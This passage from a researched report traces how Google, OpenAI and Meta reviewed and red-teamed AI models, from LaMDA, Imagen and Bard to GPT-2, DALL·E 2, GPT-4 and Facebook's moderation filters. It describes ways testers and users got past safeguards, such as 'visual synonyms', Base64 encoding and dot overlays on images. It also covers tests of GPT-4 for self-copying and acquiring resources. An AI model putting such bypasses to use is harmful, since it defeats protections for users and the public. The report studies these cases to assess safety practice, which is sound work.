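These changes did not reassure everyone. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that "it was a scary time" for those who remained. She said ethical AI researchers are hired to say when a product isn't ready for the public, which slows the company down. Another former employee said managers had routinely discouraged them from working on fairness, and that this had affected their performance review.

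Moorosi later worked at an institute that Gebru founded, so she is not a neutral witness. But her account describes a problem that would affect any internal testing. If testers think a critical finding may get them fired, some will soften it or keep it to themselves. A list of products that Google stopped cannot show how often this happened, because nobody can see the warnings that employees withheld.

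### LaMDA

In 2021, the senior council barred launches of large language models without a full review but allowed cautious research on them to continue. The disputed paper came before the rule and could have influenced it, though Google did not mention a connection.

The rule soon applied to LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), Google's model for holding conversations. By its 2022 progress update, Google had put LaMDA through 11 AI Principles reviews. Researchers also tested the quality and safety of its answers and whether it could support them with facts. Google's concerns included unfair or false answers and people's tendency to see human traits in a conversational model.

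Google decided to restrict access to LaMDA. People outside the company could try it through AI Test Kitchen, a website with experimental applications built on the model.

Google did not explain what each of the eleven reviews found or whether it changed anything. Some better evidence comes from employees who were frustrated by the company's caution. One told Bloomberg that it could be hard for Google's engineers to get access to its most advanced models, so they often first tried ideas on other companies' models. When product staff wondered why Google had been slow to bring AI to market, its public commitment to ethics tended to come up. These employees had no reason to make the reviews look good, so their complaints suggest that the restrictions were real.

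### Imagen and Parti

Google's researchers developed Imagen and Parti, two models that generate images from written descriptions, at about the same time. Google published enough about them for readers to trace a safeguard from its introduction to its partial removal.

The AI Principles reviewers saw that a model able to draw people freely could produce fake photographs of real individuals, pornography, scenes of violence and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked the models from generating any people, even in the first tests inside the company.

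As more employees got access, users complained that they could not make pictures of people, especially since similar models from other companies allowed it. The researchers then looked for a safe way to relax the rule. They generated 20,000 images of human faces and ran them through existing classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to see whether one could pick out the photorealistic faces, which might resemble a real person. If so, the system could block those and allow other pictures.

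According to Google, an existing face classifier worked well on the generated pictures, although its developers had not designed it for synthetic images. The researchers then allowed pictures of people without photorealistic faces. For example, a user could generate a cartoon of a doctor but not a photorealistic portrait of one.

Google did not publish the classifier's error rate. If it had missed 1 per cent of the faces, 200 of the 20,000 would have got through. At the same rate, a public service that received a million requests for realistic faces would let 10,000 through. An error rate that is acceptable in a test with employees may therefore be too high for a public launch.

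The test also covered only some of the harms that had led the reviewers to block pictures of people. The classifier dealt mainly with the risk that someone would mistake a generated face for a real person. Drawings can reinforce stereotypes just as photographs can, and Google acknowledged that this risk remained after it loosened the rule.

Google also had product experts red-team the models in dedicated rounds. It added filters that block words and phrases that violate its policies, such as those on sexual, hateful or violent content. The filters started out strict, and Google adjusted them as it learned more.

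Google's own evaluations of Imagen found three main faults:

- Human judges rated its pictures much more favourably when they contained no people, which suggests that it drew people badly.
- It tended to generate people with lighter skin, and to show men and women in the professions that Western stereotypes assign to them.
- Pictures of activities, events and objects also reflected social and cultural biases, so a complete ban on people would not have solved the problem.

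Google traced much of this to Imagen's training data, which came from the web and was mostly uncurated. It decided not to release Imagen for public use without further safeguards.

Google eventually stopped the launch of Imagen. It had earlier changed the models to ban images of people, then to allow most of them again. Google cited test results as reasons for both allowing these images and stopping the launch, which is more explanation than it gave for face recognition or LaMDA, but it is the only source for this account. It described its bias assessments as small and preliminary and left a thorough analysis for later, but they were apparently enough to stop a release in 2022.

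The users' complaints are a reason for some caution about this case, because Google loosened its rule only after people had compared its models unfavourably with competitors'. The researchers ran a test before changing the rule, and the new rule was still a restriction. But comparisons with competitors had begun to influence which safeguards Google tested, even when it had no public product.

### The "code red" and Bard

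In December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's senior leaders declared a competitive "code red" and became willing to take more risk, according to employees who spoke to Bloomberg. Leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of new products if Google called them "experiments". Bloomberg's investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted in April 2023, drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents.

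That month Jen Gennai, the founder of the Responsible Innovation team, called her staff to a meeting and told them that a product's readiness score would still have to reach 100 per cent for child safety, but might not need to reach 99 per cent for fairness. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said, and that could be enough for a launch.

Her wording was tentative, and it is unclear whether Google made the lower figure a formal rule. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the score, so outsiders cannot tell how much unfairness a score of 80 would allow. But she led the team that ran the reviews, and she was telling her staff to expect a lower standard for the sake of speed. A numerical threshold gives reviewers a clear reason to hold back a product only as long as managers don't lower it.

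Before launching Bard, a chatbot that initially ran on a version of LaMDA, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or plainly wrong.

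In March, members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. According to her, they decided that "a limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

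The two accounts are compatible on the main facts: the reviewers thought Bard was not ready, and Google released it anyway. They differ on Gennai's role in the decision. If her version is right, she did not suppress the evaluation, and the case went to senior leaders much as Google's procedure required. The 2021 rule required a full review before launching a language model, but it did not require the company to follow the reviewers' advice.

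Google says it modified Bard and restricted the launch. In the view of the reviewers who had wanted to hold Bard back, their main finding was documented and overruled. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The public got access to Bard while the reviewers still considered it unsafe, which differs clearly from how Google treated LaMDA and Imagen a few months earlier.

Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had carried out sufficient safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw some positive changes in the company as a result of the code red. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was continuing to invest in the teams working on it.

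The staff responsible for safety and ethics said they had been told not to get in the way of the new generative AI tools or try to kill them. The responsible AI team had lost at least three members, including its head of governance and programmes, in company-wide layoffs that January.

Comparing LaMDA with Bard comes close to a natural experiment. In 2022 Google limited outsiders to a few small applications of LaMDA, but in 2023 it opened Bard, a chatbot built on closely related technology, to the public. Reviewers raised similar concerns in both cases, and the main change between them was in the competition Google faced.

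### What happened to the teams and the Principles

In 2022, Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity and presented the move as a sign of maturity. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the team had about 30 people when Google moved most of them to trust and safety in January 2024. Nobody appears to have lost their job. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's summary of the Wired article.

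In April 2024 Google also moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, the lab that builds its most advanced models. Google said in *Building for our AI future* that the move would put the teams closer to where it built and scaled its models, and that it was investing more in testing. Testers who work near developers can find problems earlier, although they may find it harder to oppose colleagues they see every day.

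In February 2025, Google revised its AI Principles and removed its promise not to build weapons, which had been the most specific result of the Maven protest. A reviewer who objected to a military project after that would need other grounds for refusing it.

Military work caused conflict at Google again. In May, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on a union vote at Google DeepMind amid an internal backlash against military AI contracts, including one with the Pentagon. A former DeepMind researcher wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the restrictions in Google's contract were even weaker than those in OpenAI's. The essay is one person's account, and the researcher warns that readers cannot verify its descriptions of private conversations.

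In Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026*, Laurie Richardson, the head of trust and safety, wrote that responsibility is "not only about stopping bad outcomes" but also about giving people broad access to AI. The argument dates back to at least 2022, when reviewers had to consider the harm of not launching a product. By 2026, Google had moved most of those reviewers to the department Richardson ran.

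In late August 2026 Google was preparing to move another team, this time from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy. About 90 people who worked on AI responsibility were to move in early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studying the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

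Some members feared they would lose access to the work of the people developing Gemini, Google's main family of models, and would no longer know which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

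Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to inform the safety of its models and products. In 2024 it had said it was moving such teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models.

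## How did OpenAI invite outsiders to test its models, and what did they change?

Google relied mostly on its own employees to review and test its models. OpenAI involved outsiders more, starting with the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Outsiders had their clearest effect on DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI opened to its first users in April 2022. They found a gap in its safeguards, which OpenAI fixed before the launch. They also advised OpenAI to let only trusted people use it at first, and OpenAI did so.

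### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 continues a piece of text by predicting one word after another. A model's size is usually measured in parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and larger models generally write better. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and held back the larger ones because it was worried about misuse. It then released three more versions, the last in November.

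| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

This was a staged release, in which a company gives access to a model in steps and watches for harm between steps. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the pauses gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

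OpenAI seems to have settled on a staged release only after the first release. According to MIT Technology Review, the company revised its position in May, from withholding the full model to publishing larger and larger versions. In November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan". The word "original" is slightly inaccurate if the plan came after the first release, but OpenAI did keep to the plan after adopting it.

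Four research institutions studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. They had access to the 774-million-parameter version and also to the full model before the public did. As OpenAI described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, each had its own subject:

- Cornell University studied how easily people believe disinformation written by a language model.
- The terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could misuse GPT-2.
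- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on specialised material.

OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement that other organisations could use to share unreleased models. The partners' work was closer to academic research than to red teaming, because they had months to study a question and could publish what they found.

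### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell asked people to judge whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. The 72 per cent figure is for articles that a person had selected from GPT-2's output, as someone running a disinformation campaign probably would.

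OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It published the 774-million-parameter model at the same time.

Cornell later compared the different sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point credibility scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the next size 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Model size roughly doubled at each step, but the score rose by 0.65 the first time and only 0.19 the second. OpenAI said the small increase made it "more inclined to release" the full model.

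The extra risk looked small because OpenAI compared the full model with one that anybody could already download. Compared with the version from May, the increase was 0.84. A company that always compares its next model with the last one it released can add a little risk each time without ever asking whether the total increase is safe. But OpenAI's comparison is still relevant to the November decision, because withholding the full model wouldn't have taken the smaller one back.

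The Middlebury researchers successfully fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a chosen set of texts) to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They also found that detection software had low accuracy on the resulting texts, though it could still give experts reasonable suspicion that somebody was using a machine to write propaganda.

Detecting generated text mattered because it was one of the main defences against misuse. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate.

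Suppose, for example, that a website receives a million articles, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000. A detector that classifies 95 per cent of both kinds correctly would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's articles, but it would also flag 49,500 articles by people. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged articles would be by GPT-2. If the detector were right 99.9 per cent of the time, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, so about 91 per cent of the flagged articles would be by GPT-2.

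OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that detectors trained on such text were more reliable. It gave this as a reason for publishing the full model. It also published the detector, while acknowledging that this would help people evade it.

OpenAI's own staff probed GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias and used the results in a model card. The company admitted that these probes were not comprehensive.

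### Did the findings decide GPT-2's release?

In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the model it had just released, could change the plan. This was a useful commitment in principle, because OpenAI had told people in advance what might make it stop. But it didn't say how serious a finding would have to be.

OpenAI restricted access to the model for nine months. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the model despite Middlebury's evidence that misuse was possible. It documented the extremism finding but took no further action on it. Cornell's scores probably made OpenAI more comfortable with a release it had already planned.

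Outside developers also weakened the case for delaying the full model's release. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the full GPT-2. No one had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size by then, but other developers released larger models between August and November. OpenAI acknowledged that determined people could build such models without its help.

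OpenAI said it kept to its schedule after larger models had appeared because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release, so these replications don't explain the release date. The final weeks of waiting added little protection, and OpenAI might have released the model earlier if replications had been the main influence.

The example did affect some other developers. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted similar approaches. AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, citing the size of the models that others had made public.

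In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman noted that GPT-2's staged release had caused debate but that some people still recommended the method. Substantial research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. GPT-2's partners therefore had reasonable time to study some questions, such as whether people find its articles credible, but much less time to study how widespread machine-written text would affect public debate.

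### GPT-3 and Codex

OpenAI released its next language model, GPT-3, to customers while researchers were still studying its faults. The company gave access only to developers and businesses it had vetted, but they could build commercial products with the model. OpenAI already knew about some of the model's biases. For example, it disproportionately associated Muslims with violence and terrorism.

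In 2021 a Vox journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, whether it made sense for scholars to probe GPT-3 for bias while companies were already using it. Agarwal replied that "so far, our strategy has been to have it happen in parallel" and that perhaps this should change for future models, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022).

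Testing in parallel helps because customers find problems that a researcher would not think of. But by then OpenAI has promised people a service, and they may have built products on it. If testing finds bias, OpenAI can still add a filter or a warning, although withdrawing the model is much harder.

OpenAI also made "preliminary risk assessments" when it launched GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says in a footnote that these assessments helped OpenAI prepare for outside testing of later models. According to the paper, external red teaming of OpenAI's most advanced models began with DALL·E 2 in 2022.

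### DALL·E 2: the testers and the filter

DALL·E 2 generated images from written descriptions and could also replace part of an existing picture, a technique called inpainting. Ahmad and colleagues think outside testers are especially useful for such new kinds of interaction, because developers do not yet have reliable standard tests for them and may not know what a good test would measure.

OpenAI had already tried to make DALL·E 2 safer by changing its training data. As it explained in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images and gave some of the remaining images more influence than others. Sexual images could disproportionately harm women, but removing them also made DALL·E 2 generate fewer images of women in general.

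In February 2022, two months before the preview, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for as many flaws and vulnerabilities as they could. That left the company time to change both the model's safeguards and the release plan.

The testers found they could get around the safeguards against sexually explicit images with what Ahmad and colleagues call "visual synonyms". Two things can look alike in a picture even if the words for them have little in common, so a filter that looks for forbidden words will miss a harmless-sounding description of something that resembles a forbidden image. Adding more explicit words to the filter would not solve this, because the user doesn't need any of them.

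OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before it released DALL·E 2. This is a clear case of outside testing changing a product, because the testers found a specific fault and the company then repaired it. OpenAI's staff are the source for both the finding and the repair, and they do not say how often the trick still worked afterwards. OpenAI's own testers might have found the gap later, but they had designed the safeguards and apparently missed it, which supports the argument for inviting people who had not designed them.

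When OpenAI prepared DALL·E 3, the next version, open-ended red teaming again found ways to produce sexually explicit content, as well as gaps concerning self-harm and images that could spread misinformation. The company added several layers of protection. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a classifier that checks users' requests, and ChatGPT, which passed requests to the image generator, refused to write prompts on some sensitive topics.

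### DALL·E 2: who could use it

One of the testers' main recommendations was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI adopted it. At first, only about 400 people could use DALL·E 2: OpenAI's employees and board members, plus academics and artists the company had chosen. None could use it commercially, a stricter rule than the one for GPT-3.

The testers' recommendation was probably only part of the reason OpenAI started with a small group. The company had released GPT-2 in stages and vetted GPT-3's customers, so it might well have started small anyway. Agarwal had also suggested in 2021 that OpenAI might change the order of testing and release. The recommendation may have made the group smaller, or given employees who wanted a cautious launch a stronger argument, but there is no direct evidence of either.

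OpenAI also kept more control over DALL·E 2 than it had over GPT-2. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could keep it, so OpenAI could not undo a release. Users reached DALL·E 2 through a service that OpenAI ran, so the company could quickly change the filters or close the account of someone who broke the rules.

Hosting a model this way only helps while the developer controls the model itself. In 2022, Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion, another image generator, as a hosted service. It planned to release the weights, the parameters needed to run the model, later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman uses the case to show why a staged release needs protection against leaks.

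### What OpenAI learned from the first users

OpenAI used the preview as a second round of testing. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had created more than 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI had improved its text filters and adjusted the automated system that detects violations. It then planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list.

Less than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those and deactivated the accounts. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, fewer than 1,500 would have been flagged and fewer than about 450 confirmed as violations.

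These low numbers were a reason to admit more people gradually, but they weren't good evidence of how the general public would behave. OpenAI had picked the first users because it trusted them, and people who want to create abusive images are unlikely to apply for a closely monitored trial under their own names. The count also leaves out violations that neither a filter nor a person noticed.

OpenAI had asked these users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces while it worked on the model's biases. It believed the request had limited harm, and it asked the same of the newcomers. Such a request works best in a small group. Google was stricter with Imagen and Parti, which blocked such pictures.

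When OpenAI opened the preview of DALL·E 2, it knew about the model's biases but had only documented them. Its document on the model's risks included pictures generated for the words "lawyer" and "flight attendant" as examples of stereotyping. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, told Vox that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias and that much of the work therefore consisted of being open with users about it.

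A few months into the preview, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 responded to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The change was made at the system level and did not require retraining the model.

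The factor of 12 is hard to interpret without the starting figure. It could mean an increase from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent, and only the second would mean that the problem was mostly solved. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford University, told Vox that the field had no agreed standards for measuring such biases. Each company could therefore choose its own.

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 as a beta, an early public version, in July 2022. OpenAI wrote in *DALL·E 2* that it had added users as it learned more about the technology and "gained confidence" in its safety systems. This account is plausible, because access grew in steps and the safeguards changed between them. However, OpenAI had not published how many violations would make it stop admitting people, so outsiders could not check how much confidence it considered enough.

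### Competition and the decision to release

Brundage gave Vox two reasons for the preview. The first was that researchers can't predict everything in advance, so "it's valuable to get in contact with reality". The second was that some of OpenAI's researchers "were excited to get this out" because they saw that others were catching up.

The second reason is notable because it came from a senior employee in an interview about safety, where he had no obvious motive to mention it. OpenAI followed the testers' advice by keeping the first group small, so his remark doesn't show that competition overrode that advice. But the testers influenced how OpenAI released the model, while the wish to stay ahead was a reason to release it at all. Michigan Public (2022), reporting on the wider launch in July, described OpenAI as competing with Google, Amazon and Facebook, which were building similar tools.

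Vox also questioned Brundage's first reason, because OpenAI already knew about many of the recurring problems and it was not clear that learning about others justified an immediate launch, even a limited one. Some experts wanted companies to wait until research on AI ethics had caught up. But a company that waited alone would not slow its competitors down, and it would lose what it could learn from real users.

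OpenAI had recognised in its document on DALL·E 2's risks a related danger, that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest more in similar technology. None of the company's measures, such as filtering and limiting access to a small group of users, could address this risk, because it came from showing people that the model existed and worked well.

Google may have responded to the kind of pressure that OpenAI had described. It loosened Imagen's ban on pictures of people after employees compared Imagen with competitors' models, though they did not necessarily have OpenAI's preview in mind.

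### ChatGPT and the trial in India

Much less is known about how OpenAI tested ChatGPT before its release in November 2022 than about how it tested DALL·E 2. OpenAI said in its announcement that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had informed the chatbot's safeguards, and that training on people's ratings of answers had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful replies. Ahmad and colleagues list five system cards that describe red teaming of OpenAI's language and image models, beginning with GPT-4, but none is for the first version of ChatGPT.

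ChatGPT, which changed the whole industry's idea of how fast to move, had no public record of outside testing comparable to DALL·E 2's. OpenAI's staff and some outsiders may have tested it. But OpenAI opened it to everyone at once, without first limiting it to a few hundred trusted users for months.

By then OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a more capable model, and had outside experts testing it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was preparing to use the model in its search engine Bing. A joint board of the two companies was supposed to approve the safety of important releases.

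Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tried the new technology on users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the trial, but later acknowledged that it had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

This is one of the better-supported cases, because Microsoft had an interest in denying the story but eventually confirmed its central point. The trial appears to have been small, but it matters because a partner was able to put an unreleased model in front of ordinary people while OpenAI's invited experts were still examining it. Choosing testers carefully gave OpenAI little protection if another company could skip the review.

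### GPT-4's outside testers

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4, starting in 2022. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, law, education and disinformation. OpenAI gave priority to testing what the model could do in the natural sciences, whether it could help attack computer systems, and whether it might act autonomously or try to gain power. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published some of the findings in the model's system card, a longer counterpart to a model card, covering the system's risks and safeguards.

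The card contains pairs of answers from an early version and the version that OpenAI launched. In one pair, the tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar. The early version listed several methods, while the launched version refused. The pairs, which OpenAI chose, show that the model changed a great deal during testing. They don't prove that the testers caused each change, since OpenAI was also training the model to refuse dangerous requests for other reasons.

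Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found GPT-4 could convert text to and from Base64, a standard way of representing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. People can't read such a string at a glance, and a filter that searches for ordinary words may miss what it contains. OpenAI's immediate response was to run more tests rather than change the product. These tests examined whether one model could encrypt or compress a text in a way that another model could read.

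The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at this. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the centre could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses the centre had seen.

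These are serious limitations for a test of what a model can do. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary instructions do not, as Middlebury's researchers had shown with GPT-2. And a model that fails a task because it can only handle short texts may succeed once the developer removes that limit.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its choice of testers favoured people with ties to AI research and with Western, English-speaking backgrounds. Their interests probably influenced which risks they noticed. The card added that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans, which is fair, since testers could report a danger but had no vote on the launch.

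### How OpenAI later described its method

In November 2024 Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI organised outside testing. The company chooses the testers, chooses which version of the model they will see, gives them instructions and tools, and then turns their reports into tests that it can repeat.

OpenAI's staff usually decide first which risks deserve attention, based on early results, problems with previous models and how they expect people to use the product. They then look for suitable testers, who can suggest further risks to examine. For DALL·E 3, the company looked for people who knew about misleading images and bias. For the o1 models, which were better at reasoning, it asked scientists to examine biological experiment protocols and laboratory safety.

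The version that OpenAI gives the testers affects what they can find.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Its first abilities and basic risks | It is harder to use and behaves differently from the final product |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | The final product may be safer or less safe |
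| Model and surrounding system with safeguards, before launch | Whether filters and other protections work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service |
| Released product | How the complete system works | The public already has access |

A thorough campaign would need several of these versions. Testers need the finished system to check whether OpenAI's filters work, and they may also need a model without safeguards to learn how dangerous it would be if the filters failed. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that testers may work with several versions during one campaign, but it doesn't say that they always will.

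When OpenAI wants to discover unknown risks, it lets testers explore as they like. When it wants to check a particular safeguard, it may specify the subject, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the report. Testers may use the ordinary product, a special page that shows several answers side by side, or direct access through software, which lets them send many requests automatically.

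The reports normally include the exact request and answer, the type of problem and a rating of how serious it is. The tester may also explain the rating, which is important because two people can disagree about how dangerous the same answer is, particularly on a technical subject.

OpenAI then decides whether each example breaks one of its existing policies. If no policy covers it, the company may write a new one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may have different expectations of what is safe, but under this procedure the company makes the final decision.

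### From one test to many

Outside testing is slow and expensive, and its results become outdated when the company changes the model. OpenAI therefore bases automated tests on testers' requests.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI took requests that expert testers had written on subjects such as misinformation, used GPT-4 to generate many similar ones, and ran them through the system. Another program based on GPT-4 checked whether the language model that wrote instructions for DALL·E 3 had refused each unsafe request or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable. OpenAI could repeat this test after every change without inviting the testers back.

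Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This behavior was unintended and could help people commit fraud. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop safeguards and an automatic check that the model was speaking in one of its approved voices. The recordings included a range of accents, so the company could also compare how well the model performed for different speakers.

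Automated tests are better at finding variants of a known fault than faults no one has thought of. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by training one model to attack another and rewarding it both for attacks that succeeded and for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. Previous automated attackers had tended either to repeat a few tricks or to produce new ones that did not work.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Reading violent or hateful material can harm testers psychologically, especially those from groups that the material targets. Testers also see new models before their competitors in research or business. This may be unfair to others, and could make testers reluctant to criticise OpenAI, since it decides whom to invite next time.

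They list independence as a benefit of outside testing because it reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Outside testing does reduce such conflicts compared with testing by employees, but OpenAI still selects the outsiders and judges the results, which limits their independence.

They come close to admitting this in their conclusion, where they write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". In other words, someone outside the company should decide how much risk is too much, and the company should have to answer for what testers find. DALL·E 2's testers found a fault and OpenAI fixed it, but they would have had no such threshold to appeal to if OpenAI had refused.

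### Less time for testing in 2025

OpenAI was still using outside testers in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. It tested the safeguards with requests from three sources, one of which was manual red teaming by outsiders (OpenAI, 2025). By then, outsiders had been part of its testing of image generators for three years, alongside other methods.

OpenAI seems to have shortened the testing time for some models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months previously. One person who had worked on GPT-4 recalled having six months. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure.

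OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That explanation is reasonable for tests that a computer can repeat overnight, but less convincing for open-ended exploration by experts. One tester told the newspaper that people had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

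## What did Meta test itself, what did it open to outsiders, and what followed?

Facebook, later Meta, more often let anyone take part in testing, whereas OpenAI picked its outside testers individually. Facebook ran public contests with cash prizes, and in 2022 Meta released three language models in forms that outsiders could try. But outsiders worked mostly on datasets and research models, while the company's own staff tested the systems that moderated Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 the company acted against two groups that were studying its platforms without permission.

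### The AI Red Team

Facebook uses AI to find posts that break its rules, such as pornography and hate speech. In 2018 Cristian Canton, who ran a group working on image filters, organised a three-day "risk-a-thon" in which employees from across the company competed to get past these systems. One team confused the hate speech filter by mixing languages in a single post. Another found a way to hide nudity from the image filter, as Simonite (2020) reported for Wired in *Facebook's 'Red Team' Hacks Its Own AI Programs*. Facebook did not consider the nudity problem urgent.

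In early 2019 Instagram users began exploiting the same weakness by laying dots or a grid over photographs of bare skin, which the filter then no longer recognised. The Hustle's *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn* reports that users switched to other shapes when Facebook noticed. Simonite reports that engineers eventually added a second system, which looks for such a pattern and fills it in from the surrounding pixels, so that the filter can classify something closer to the original picture.

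The risk-a-thon had therefore found the fault before the attack, but Facebook changed the product only afterwards. Waiting may have been reasonable in 2018, since a contest like this turns up many weaknesses and nobody was known to be using this one. But the delay meant that human reviewers had to deal with the pictures the filter missed. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), like Majumdar and colleagues, calls for a plan and the resources to fix what testers find. In 2018 Facebook had testers for three days and no permanent AI red team to press for repairs.

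Canton has a stake in this story, because it makes his event look prescient and he went on to lead the red team. But the story is also that Facebook, his employer, set aside a correct warning, and neither he nor the company had much reason to invent that.

Facebook founded the AI Red Team in 2019, after the Instagram attacks. The team worked on weaknesses that people could use to spread misinformation or interfere in elections, according to *Cristian Canton*, an RSA Conference speaker biography. It also measured how well the company's moderation systems withstood deliberate attacks and hosted an event for AI red teams from other companies and universities, according to RSA Conference's *Stefan Hermanek*.

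Some members of the AI Red Team later worked on generative models. Joanna Bitton, an engineer on the team, co-authored Code Llama, a 2023 model that writes computer code, according to Meta AI's page *Joanna Bitton*. *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (2023) reports that Meta hired 350 red teamers, including outside experts, in July 2023. Before that, the AI Red Team's best-known project with outsiders was a contest.

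### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In the contest, "deepfake" meant a video in which a neural network had replaced one person's face with another's. Researchers were getting better at making deepfakes, but few were working on ways to detect them. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, wrote on Facebook's technology site that he had discussed this problem with the AI Red Team in spring 2019, and that they decided at that meeting to hold a public contest.

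Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and academics from several universities. It spent around $10 million on the project, according to Engadget, and the prizes totalled $1 million. A steering committee at the Partnership on AI considered how detectors could help journalists and fact-checkers without helping forgers evade detection. Its conclusions influenced the scoring rules and the terms of access to the entrants' models.

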